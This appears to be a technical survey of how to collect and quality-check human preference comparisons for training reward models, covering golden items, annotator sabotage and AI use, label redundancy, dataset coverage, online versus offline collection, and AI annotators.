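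Checco and colleagues report that workers who used the attack system spent more time on the golden items but didn't neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. Even so, a team could no longer use the golden scores to judge how well people do the ordinary tasks.

Annotators may not need to work together to find clues to the expected answers. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) invited back 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies and found a systematic pattern in their answers. It recommends making sure that a file's metadata doesn't match the expected answer. For comparisons, the clue could be a file name, a faster loading time or the style of an older model, as with the golden items in Ziegler's online project.

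The same researchers then put two new sets of golden items into each session. They used one to reject bad submissions and the other only to check the result. They rejected 38.8% of submissions based on the first set, and participants in the remaining submissions passed the second set 97.5% of the time. A text project could copy this design with little extra work. If annotators do well on golden items the team has used for months but poorly on a fresh set, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones.

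### Contractors who use AI or choose the worst answer

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI in their work. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that employers have caught many of them. Another admitted to using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said that its contracts forbid using AI this way and that it removes anyone it catches.

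One document that Cox obtained forbids contractors who review others' work to use AI detectors, on the grounds that the tools are unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI either, even to correct their grammar. They look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. They aren't supposed to tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help people hide their use of AI.

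The caution about detectors is justified. Suppose 4% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag 360 people who used AI and 480 who didn't. Human reviewers can also be wrong, and a contractor who never learns the reason for a suspicion can't easily respond to it.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage the training. This person sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. These two behaviours require different checks.

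| Behaviour | Golden items | Agreement with other annotators | Times and written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | About 50% right | About 50% | Often very fast, with vague reasons |
| Choosing the worse answer | Far below 50% | Far below 50% | May look normal |
| Asking an AI model | Probably a pass | Normal or high | Fast, with similar wording each time |

Golden items will usually expose someone who always guesses. Someone who guesses on half of the pairs and is right on 85% of the rest will pass the 30-item test about a third of the time, so the team has to keep testing. Consistent sabotage is even easier to find, because a person has to understand the task to be wrong 85% of the time. But a careful saboteur would answer obvious golden items correctly and choose the worse answer only when the difference is subtle. To catch this, the team would need golden items with subtle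 faults and a second person to check a random sample of that annotator's ordinary labels.

Annotators who use AI are the hardest to catch with these methods, because a good model will pass most golden tests and agree with careful annotators. The team could add pairs that its trusted judges have found popular AI models get wrong, for instance because a legal deadline changed recently. It could then review the work of any annotator who makes the same mistakes as a model on many of these pairs. Requiring a short reason for each choice, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, gives reviewers more to check, although an AI model can write the reasons too. If the team doesn't notice the AI use, it pays for human judgment but gets labels from an unknown model.

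### Three labels on one pair or one label on three

A team that can afford 30,000 labels could collect one on each of 30,000 pairs or three on each of 10,000. A label that is right with probability a carries 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits of information about which answer is better. Suppose annotators are right 72% of the time and their errors are independent. Each label then carries 0.145 bits.

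| How the team uses 30,000 labels | Total information about which answers are better |
|---|---|
| One label on each of 30,000 pairs | 4,300 bits |
| Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, all kept | 3,600 bits |
| Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, reduced to the majority choice | 3,000 bits |

Single labels perform best, and they also cover three times as many pairs. Majority voting performs worst because it counts a 2–1 vote the same as a unanimous one. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

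They did check what repeated labels would add. Where they had enough of them, the majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. The figure would have been 81% if annotators made independent errors and researchers were always right. Most of the shortfall could come from the researchers' own errors rather than from mistakes the annotators shared. If the researchers were right only 84% of the time, as their agreement rate suggests, the same calculation predicts 78%, although the agreement rate comes from a different set of pairs.

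HelpSteer2 is evidence for the opposite view. Wang and colleagues used several annotators per answer because their early tests suggested that agreement was crucial for training. The same model scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 but only 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, which has about ten times as many pairs. HelpSteer2's newer candidate answers probably explain part of that gap.

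One label per pair is probably the better default for training data, but test pairs benefit from more. If annotators are right 72% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 72% of single labels, which makes improvements hard to see. Taking the majority of three labels per test pair raises that limit to about 81%. The team also needs repeated labels on a sample of the training pairs to estimate annotators' accuracy and find out what they disagree about.

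### Mistakes or preferences?

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for unreliable labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had eight public reward models score both answers in every pair. In 7% of the pairs, all eight gave the higher score to the answer the original worker had rejected. In another 19%, only one to three models scored the worker's choice higher. The total, 26%, is close to the quarter of the same data on which the Fudan researchers' models contradicted the labels.

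To find out why, Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 160 of the pairs and explain their choices. Unlike the original workers, these annotators could also call both answers good or both bad. Yeh and colleagues traced the problems to six sources.

| Source of unreliability | Label contradicts all eight models | Both answers bad | New annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original worker made a mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
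| The request is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| People use different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| People draw the line in different places | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both answers give harmful advice | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both answers are false or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The first column includes only pairs on which most of the new annotators also rejected the original choice, so it overstates the share of mistakes among all labels that contradict the models. Still, a label that contradicts every model and most of the new annotators is usually a mistake. In one such pair, a user asked what else to do on a date besides playing board games, and the worker chose the answer that suggested board games. In the last column, where people disagree among themselves, they nearly always differ over taste, criteria or thresholds.

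Yeh and colleagues used this to clean the data automatically. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight models and removed the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers in those pairs were often bad. They kept the rest, then trained a model with DPO on the cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged this model's answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data 77% of the time.

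That figure counts ties as successes, and the cleaning may have replaced human preferences with AI ones. Some of the eight reward models had learned from AI labels, and another AI model judged the result. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match what people prefer. It would be safer to use the method as they suggest for new datasets, by asking annotators to recheck labels that contradict every model and adding a "both are bad" button.

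Some experimental evidence supports keeping the disputed pairs. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI summarisation data. The sets were chosen for high agreement, low agreement, a balanced range of agreement, or at random. The balanced set gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave by far the least accurate. Scores from the high-agreement model tracked experts' ratings of factual consistency best, while scores from the balanced model tracked coherence and relevance better. This may be because people agree more easily on factual errors than on which details matter.

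Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that most disagreement is a matter of preference. They studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, in which four people judged every pair. They counted a pair as divided if annotators chose different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. They read samples of the divided pairs and found that the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor, contributed to 14% and 24%.

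Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often gave one answer a clear advantage even when annotators were divided, and training on every individual label instead of the majority choice didn't solve this. They propose predicting a range of rewards for each answer. An answer that everyone finds acceptable could have the same average reward as one that half of people love and half dislike, but the second would have a wider range. Given one pair that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, their model was 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to give the first a higher disagreement score. A team could use these predictions to decide when the policy should ask what the user wants.

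Their evidence about causes is weaker than their evidence that people disagree. They inferred the causes by reading the answers, and when three of them sorted the same pairs by cause, their kappa was just under 0.6. An annotator who likes detail can also give the same label as one who picks the longer answer without reading it. InstructGPT also offers some evidence that differences between annotators are modest. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time.

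When Stiennon and the other researchers on the summarisation project discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that most of their disagreements came from something one of them had missed, though perhaps the more confident person won the argument. A team could separate mistakes from differences in preference more directly by showing two annotators each other's reasons and having them judge the pair again in private. An annotator who changes her choice after learning that a response gives the wrong deadline had made a mistake, while two annotators who both keep their choices probably have different preferences. None of these studies reports such a test with ordinary annotators on open-ended requests, so we don't know how much of the disagreement is error.

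## Whether a fixed dataset still serves once the model has changed

A comparison dataset records preferences only among the answers that annotators saw, however careful the labeling. Training changes the answers that the policy writes, so the reward model soon has to score text that differs from anything in the dataset. How much this matters depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well its answers represent those that the trained policy writes.

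### What coverage guarantees

Let μ(y|x) be the share of the dataset's answers to task x that are answer y, and let e(x, y) be the error in the reward model's score for that answer. Suppose the policy writes no answer more than C times as often as the dataset contains it, so that π(y|x) ≤ C · μ(y|x). Then

Σ π(y|x) e(x, y)² ≤ C · Σ μ(y|x) e(x, y)²,

because every term on the left is at most C times the matching term on the right. If the mix of tasks stays the same, the mean squared error on the policy's answers is therefore at most C times the error on the dataset.

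Suppose 1% of the answers in the tenants' dataset include a ready-made letter to the landlord. The reward model overrates some of these letters, and policy training makes them more common until half of all answers include one. C is then at least 50. C is higher if the policy mostly produces one particular letter, because C depends on the answer whose share has grown the most. If the reward model is typically off by 2 points on letters and by 0.2 on everything else, the errors are as follows.

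| | Answers with a letter | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1% | 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Policy's answers | 50% | 0.50 × 4 + 0.50 × 0.04 = 2.02 |

The error has grown 25-fold although the reward model is the same. Testing it on held-out comparisons from the dataset wouldn't reveal this, because only 1% of those answers include a letter.

Comparisons between two letters are even scarcer. If the team paired its answers at random, about one pair in 10,000 contains two letters, compared with a quarter of the pairs from the new policy. The reward model may have learned fairly well how letters compare with other answers but almost nothing about which letters are good. A team that expected this shift could ask the starting model for letters until they made up 10% of the candidates, so that a rise to 50% would be only fivefold. But this works only for kinds of answers that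 someone anticipates.

For whole answers, C is usually so large that the bound is useless. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, the average log-ratio was 14, so some summaries became at least e^14, or 1.2 million, times as probable as under the starting model. Annotators still liked the results, so the reward model had evidently learned about qualities that the new summaries shared with the old ones. It is probably more important for a dataset to cover those qualities than the exact answers.

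### Why theory recommends caution

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) define coverage in terms of such qualities of the answers. They assume that each answer is described by a list of known numbers, called features, that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In a language model, the features would be its internal state just before the last layer, and the paper treats these features as fixed. A comparison helps estimate a feature's weight only if its answers differ on that feature.

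They then prove a guarantee for a cautious policy, which judges answers by a low estimate of their reward instead of the best estimate. Apart from constants, its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

√[(d + log(1/δ)) / n] × ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖,

where n is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The vector φ* holds the average features of the best policy's answers, v is a reference point such as the most common features in the data, and Σ is the average of ddᵀ over the comparisons, where the vector d again lists how two answers differ. The second factor is small if many pairs in the dataset differ in the same ways as φ* and v do. The dataset therefore doesn't have to cover every possible answer, only those of a policy worth matching.

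Suppose the reward model gives an ordinary answer a score of 1.0 with a margin of error of 0.2, and a letter 1.5 with a margin of 1.2. A policy that maximizes the score writes the letter. If the margin is first subtracted from each score as a precaution, the ordinary answer scores 0.8 and the letter 0.3, so the policy writes the ordinary answer.

Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four possible answers in which trusting the scores leaves an average shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the team collects. With caution, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. More data may not help when the scores are simply trusted, because the extra comparisons can all involve answers that were already well covered. If a letter appears in only one comparison and is really 1 point worse than its rival, it still has a 27% chance of winning,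 and ten thousand more comparisons of other answers wouldn't correct the resulting error.

A real reward model's features change during training, so teams can't apply this method directly. They usually substitute a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which the proof supports, at least if the starting model's answers are well represented in the data. But the penalty is crude, because it treats a new wording of familiar advice the same as a kind of advice no annotator has judged if both were equally improbable under the starting model. The guarantee helps explain why caution works, but its constant grows exponentially with the largest possible score and is already about 57 when that score is 4, so teams can't use it to work out how many comparisons to buy.

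### From Pong to Llama 2

The computer game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle and scores when the opponent misses the ball, provided an early example of poor coverage. When Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves endlessly. A player at the start of training misses the ball often and rarely scores, so the early clips probably contained much more information about losing points than about winning them.

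Ziegler and colleagues found no advantage for online collection on two style tasks, continuing a story cheerfully and continuing it descriptively. With 5,000 labels, annotators split 50–50 between the offline and online policies on the cheerful task and 48–52 on the descriptive one. The policies had moved a fair distance from the starting model, with an average log-ratio of 10 for the cheerful task and 6 for the descriptive one. But the starting model presumably wrote both cheerful and gloomy sentences, so its answers already varied in the quality being judged.

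Their summarisers did differ. At 60,000 labels, the online version beat the offline one 64–36 on Reddit posts and 65–35 on news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit), and the offline version often wrote inaccurate summaries. The researchers warn that a gap in word overlap with the human summaries may be largely noise, because training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labels. The same caution applies to the win rates. On Reddit, the online summariser trained on 60,000 labels lost 40–60 to one trained on 30,000. Unless the extra labels did harm, chance can produce differences nearly as large as the one between online and offline collection.

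Meta collected new comparison data throughout the Llama 2 project and updated its reward models as the 14 weekly batches came in, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has learned from. The project also showed that old data is worth keeping. When Meta trained the third of five successive versions of the chat model only on answers from the second, the model got worse at some things, such as rhyming, so later versions also learned from the best answers of earlier rounds.

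Meta didn't train another model on the same number of comparisons collected only from the first version. Llama 2 is therefore good evidence that weekly rounds are workable with human annotators, but it doesn't show how much they improve the result. The growing share of near-ties may also have offset part of the gain.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

A team with a fixed dataset can still train its policy on fresh answers, because the reward model can score whatever the policy writes. DPO in its usual form trains only on the recorded pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues compared these two methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), calling the first online and the second offline. Neither involved new labels during training, so even their "online" policies relied on offline collection as defined here.

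The experiments used four public datasets: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. For each dataset, a model with 11 billion parameters replaced the human raters, relabeling the pairs and later judging the policies. One policy trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The other trained on its own answers, which were labeled during training by a preference model with 770 million parameters that had learned from the same pairs. Both policies used IPO, a training loss similar to DPO's.

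On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the policy trained on fresh answers reached a higher peak. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the difference.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers cover more possibilities | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train a new policy on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
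| The recorded answers are too poor | Train on pairs written by a finished, much better policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| A preference model judges pairs more accurately than a policy trained on them | Compare each policy's accuracy at judging pairs with its win rate | The preference model was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy didn't predict its win rate |
| The loss, which contrasts two answers, is at fault | Train only on the winning answers | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
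| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first result is surprising. The new policy saw the same answers with the same labels as in the original run, and did worse only because they came in a different order. In the original run, the policy saw each pair when it was likely to write such answers itself. When the researchers shuffled the pairs only a little, performance held up for a while, then dropped, so slightly old answers seem to be good enough.

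This doesn't rule out coverage as an explanation. When the policies trained only on winning answers, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online run. With larger policies, the shuffled pairs also came closer to the online result on two of three datasets. More importantly, the test concerned the answers the policy trained on, whereas the bound above concerns the answers the reward model learned from. Coverage did matter for the preference model, which became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data.

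A team with only one fixed dataset should therefore probably train a reward model on it and use that model to score new answers, if it has the extra compute. If the team prefers to train the policy directly on the pairs, its own starting model should write at least one answer in each pair. In these experiments, such pairs worked better than pairs from two later checkpoints, even when the checkpoints differed a lot in quality.

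### The DeepMind experiment of 2026

The strongest claim for collecting new labels comes from an experiment that Asghari and colleagues published in March 2026. They compared four methods, starting with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on demonstrations. They drew tasks in writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects from an internal collection, using 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. Each training task received one comparison, and the labels arrived in batches of 64.

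| Method | Candidates | Updates to the reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two answers from the starting model | After all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Two answers from the latest policy | After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, training again from the original models |
| Online | A random two of the current policy's 16 answers | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The two of 16 on which the reward model's 100 small networks disagree most | After every batch |

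All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline collection reached with 200,000. If each comparison takes six minutes, labeling 180,000 fewer comparisons would save annotators about 18,000 hours.

Fresh answers account for only part of this saving. The information-directed method also chose which pairs to label. Like the other online method, it trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, whereas the offline method used two random ones. A team with a fixed dataset can also use its reward model to pick the best and worst of 16, so the offline result might improve without new labels. The researchers refined each method by trial and error and may have tried this without success.

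Choosing pairs by disagreement doesn't always help either. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a simpler version, with a few reward models instead of 100 small networks, and found that it worsened performance on some tasks.

Asghari and colleagues kept the online methods from collapsing by adding a small positive number to every answer's training signal. The signal had been the answer's predicted chance of beating its rival, minus one half, so an answer with a 60% chance got 0.10 and its rival got −0.10. Adding 0.02, for example, changes these to 0.12 and −0.08, which makes the push toward the favored answer slightly stronger than the push away from its rival.

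The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, which nobody has observed. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of the offline and information-directed methods, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants for each method. If both curves continue, a million labels with the new method will match a billion collected offline. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used. The projection is also sensitive to b. Taken at face value, the tenfold and thousandfold figures imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

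The reward model that stood in for human annotators was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It calculated each answer's probability of winning, and the system sampled the choice from those probabilities. The simulated choices therefore followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlike people's choices. The same reward model also evaluated the finished policies, so exploiting its quirks would have raised a policy's win rate. A method that learns faster from this reward model may also learn its quirks faster.

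The simulation left out annotator drift, delays and quality control. Suppose 64 people each label one pair per batch, so that 20,000 labels take about 313 batches. Someone who guesses every time would fail the 30-item golden test described earlier only after about 180 tasks, and by then their guesses would have affected more than half of the updates. The team could delete those labels, but the policy would already have learned from them. Every update would also have to wait for the slowest of the 64 people. The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen comparisons of fresh answers contain more information per label, but it can't show whether people could supply them this quickly without losing quality.

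### When the team switches to another model

A team may keep using a dataset after replacing the model it was collected for, and may want to keep the old reward model too. In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good reward model works for any policy. They used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. That policy, a version of Tulu 3 8B fine-tuned only on demonstrations, averaged 54.1 across nine tests. A version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

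Reward models that matched the policy in training tasks and starting language model produced about the same results as DPO, and the best one did better. Within the range of 49.8 to 68.5, their RewardBench 2 scores made little difference. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was trained on different tasks from the policy, and dropped even more when it started from a different language model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, and changing the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't close the gap.

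The different language model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B. Sharing a base model is evidently not enough for a reward model to transfer, so a team shouldn't assume that one from the same broad family will work.

The mismatch seems to matter less when the reward model only picks the best of several finished answers. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers, their scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. This may be because the policy doesn't change, so it can't move towards answers that the reward model overrates.

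They advise teams to copy the recipe of a good reward model instead of the finished model. For a human dataset, this means keeping the comparisons and training a new reward model that starts from the same model as the new policy. Their results give some hope that old comparisons remain useful, since many different models wrote the answers in the main training set. But GPT-4o labeled that set, and the experiment didn't vary the age of the answers, so it doesn't show how long human comparisons stay useful.

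### A fixed first batch followed by rounds

A team can also collect a first batch offline, check it thoroughly, and then add smaller batches as the policy changes. The first batch teaches the reward model the general qualities of a good answer, and later batches can concentrate on the policy's new behavior. For example, to get 1,000 comparisons with at least one letter to the landlord, the tenants' team would need about 50,000 random pairs from the starting model, but only about 1,300 from the policy that writes letters half the time.

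The old comparisons should stay in the training data because they include faults that the policy no longer shows. If the reward model stopped penalizing rude answers, the policy could start producing them again. Some pairs in each new batch should also compare a new answer with one from the starting model. Otherwise nobody judges whether the new answers are better than the old ones, and the reward model has to infer it.

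In Zhu and colleagues' framework, comparisons from different rounds add up. If the first n comparisons have the matrix Σ₁ and the next m have Σ₂, the total is nΣ₁ + mΣ₂, and the second batch is most valuable where the first left the most uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs of answers whose features differ in ways that past comparisons covered poorly, which a team can calculate before anyone labels the pair. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that combining offline preferences with online exploration speeds up learning. However, all the comparisons must reflect the same version of the specification.

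The experiments also indirectly support collecting comparisons in rounds. The periodic method beat offline collection in the DeepMind experiment, and Tang and colleagues' results with slightly shuffled pairs suggest that answers needn't come from the latest policy. Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches, citing a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation on a simple dialogue task.

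A team with a budget of 10,000 comparisons might reasonably collect 6,000 first and keep 4,000 for two later rounds. The split is a guess, but holding some back has little downside. If the first policy performs well, the team can use the rest for rare tasks or save the money.

### Signs that a new batch is due

The team can decide when to collect the next batch by checking the policy at regular points during training.

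| Sign | How to check | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts people's choices less well | Have annotators compare a few hundred pairs from the current policy | The answers have become harder to tell apart |
| The reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer answers | Compare answers from the current policy with earlier ones | Annotators' standards have shifted |
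| One kind of answer has become much more common | Count letters, refusals, stock phrases and long answers, and compare with the dataset | The mix of tasks has changed |
| Several reward models trained on the same data disagree more | Score the same pairs with all of them | Some of the new tasks are unclear |

The first sign is the most direct, but it can be misread. Suppose the reward model picks the right answer in 75% of the old test pairs and 66% of 300 new ones. The margin of error on the new figure is about 5 percentage points, so the drop is probably real. But if two annotators also agree less often on the new pairs, the reward model may be no worse than before. The team should check this by collecting a second label for each new pair.

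To check the second sign, Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators sets of four answers throughout training, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and recorded how often the policy won. Since these labels served only to monitor the policy, the researchers could add them to the reward model's training data afterwards. A team that works in rounds could do the same at a few checkpoints.

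Counting kinds of answers requires no annotators and gives a minimum for C. If letters have gone from 1% to 20% of answers, C is at least 20, and it makes sense to have people judge some letters before training continues. Agreement among several reward models is less reassuring, because models that learned from the same comparisons can share a mistake, such as overrating the same letters.

If none of these signs appears, the fixed dataset is probably still good enough, as it was for the cheerful stories. It is still unclear how many labels a team would save by working in rounds, because none of these experiments both kept the human annotators' budget, training and checks the same across offline, batched and online collection and repeated the training runs often enough to separate the difference from noise.

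## How far AI models can replace human annotators

AI models can usually produce comparisons faster and more cheaply than people can. The dispute is over whether people should still label every batch, only a small set used to correct the AI labels, or nothing. Most of the evidence supports labelling a small set, but it comes from AI judges released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may need less correction.

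### When an AI label counts as biased

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a dataset with some human labels and a larger number of AI labels. It calls the AI labels biased whenever the AI judge's probability of choosing an answer differs from people's. This is stricter than counting how often the judge disagrees with the majority. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with the majority, but its labels are still biased because they exaggerate the reward gap between the two answers.

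A small set of human labels can reveal such a bias. Suppose the tenants' team has 50,000 pairs in which one answer includes a ready-made letter to the landlord. An AI judge prefers the answer with the letter 70% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.85. People label 500 of these pairs and prefer that answer 56% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.24. The margin of error on the human figure is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. But the team will find this bias only if it thinks to check the effect of letters.

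### AI labels alone

In some experiments, models trained on AI labels do better than those trained on human labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares human labels on HH-RLHF with labels from a model with only 125 million parameters. A larger model scored 64.4 on Gold Reward Accuracy when trained on the human labels, 65.9 when trained on the small model's labels, and 67.7 when trained on only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about.

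This is a low standard, since Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. The small model also had to learn from some of the data before it could label anything. And if a reward model was used to determine which answers were right, as the measure's name suggests, labels from another model may have had an advantage.

### CheemsPreference: a human set that filters GPT-4o's labels

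Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, used a small human set to clean up a larger AI-labeled one. They built their dataset, CheemsPreference, for Chinese reward models:

1. For each of 3,260 tasks, several annotators each rank three of about five answers. The team merges their rankings. If the rankings go in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), it treats those answers as equal.
2. GPT-4o compares every pair of answers to 27,861 tasks, with the answers in random order.
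3. A reward model trained on the human labels filters GPT-4o's choices, so that the remaining ones no longer contradict each other.
4. The team drops pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one.

The AI part contains 332,370 comparisons, almost nine times as many as the human part. Wen and colleagues trained the same 72-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data. CheemsBench is their own Chinese benchmark. Its score is the average of the share of pairs and the share of whole tasks that the reward model orders correctly.

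| Training labels | CheemsBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unfiltered | 54.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o, balanced for length | 57.1 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by the human-trained reward model | 63.2 | 90.9 |
| Human only | 64.7 | 89.7 |
| Human plus GPT-4o, filtered and balanced | 65.7 | 91.9 |

People labeled CheemsBench using the same procedure as for the human training set, which gives the human training labels an advantage on that benchmark. RewardBench is a fairer test because its labels come from elsewhere. On RewardBench, the human set still beat the unfiltered GPT-4o labels, but the filtered GPT-4o labels did slightly better than the human set. Human labels therefore seem to have helped more as a filter than their number suggests. The experiment didn't hold spending equal, so it doesn't show whether the human labels were worth their price.

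Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o label a copy of the benchmark. The human-labeled version better predicted how well 26 reward models would pick the best of 32 answers, even on two tests where GPT-4o itself judged the chosen answers. This may be because several people had judged each task.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: people guide the AI judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied human guidance to a much larger collection. They gathered 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The process had two stages, and people took part only in the first:

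1. AI models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs, and how to judge it.
2. Annotators correct these descriptions and choose the better answer under a strict protocol. They have to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They may consult AI models but must make the final decision themselves. Their choices form the gold set.
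3. A reward model trains on AI-labeled pairs and takes a test on the gold set. For every gold pair it gets wrong, the system fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If it gives the right choice a probability p above one half, the system fetches 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is one pair at p = 0.9.
4. Several AI judges label the fetched pairs after seeing similar gold pairs with the human choices. The system combines their votes.
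5. The team repeats the process for eight rounds, until it has about a million pairs.
6. In the second stage, another reward model trains on the gold set alone. A pair from the remaining millions stays in the dataset if its original label agrees with this model and with either the main reward model or the AI judges.

Fewer than 20 annotators together made 2,000 to 3,000 choices a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of human-verified pairs as under 500,000. Even that higher figure is less than 2% of the number of pairs in the final dataset.

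To measure what people contributed, Liu, Zeng and colleagues repeated the first stage without human guidance. The table shows average benchmark scores after the eighth round. "Reversed" means they also used rejected pairs with the labels swapped.

| Data | With human guidance | AI judges and reward model only |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered and reversed pairs | 83.0 | 74.5 |

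Training on the uncurated pairs gave a score of 72.2, so automatic filtering helped a little and human guidance helped much more. In a separate test of the first round, filtering with AI judges alone added only 0.1 points.

However, the human annotators had a lot of help from AI. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their choices raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw the AI-written descriptions, and 3.2 under the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Each version used different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the gain from unaided annotators could be chance. For many objective pairs, an AI model had marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. These annotators were allowed to use AI, unlike contractors who use it secretly.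 The results suggest that good tools and rules mattered more than a human opinion on its own.

The researchers also relabeled the gold set in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who relabeled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges with human guidance and similar gold pairs | 93% | 84% |

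The last row partly measures how well the judges imitate the process that produced the gold labels, because the judges had seen examples of its results. The comparison between the first two rows is more informative. People outperformed the AI judges by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones.

By the end of the project, the AI judges had become much stronger. Voting together, they averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs (85.8). A version of that model also trained on reversed pairs averaged 88.6. The judges still scored higher than this version on the two benchmarks that test correctness (87.8 to 83.4 on JudgeBench, for example), but lower on a benchmark of real people's votes from Chatbot Arena (75.7 to 79.8).

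The poor result for AI filtering in the first round may therefore be due more to the judges used at the time than to AI labels in general. Early judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, while later ones could search the web. Liu, Zeng and colleagues lacked the resources to run the latest reasoning models over the whole collection, and they leave open whether such models could do the work without people.

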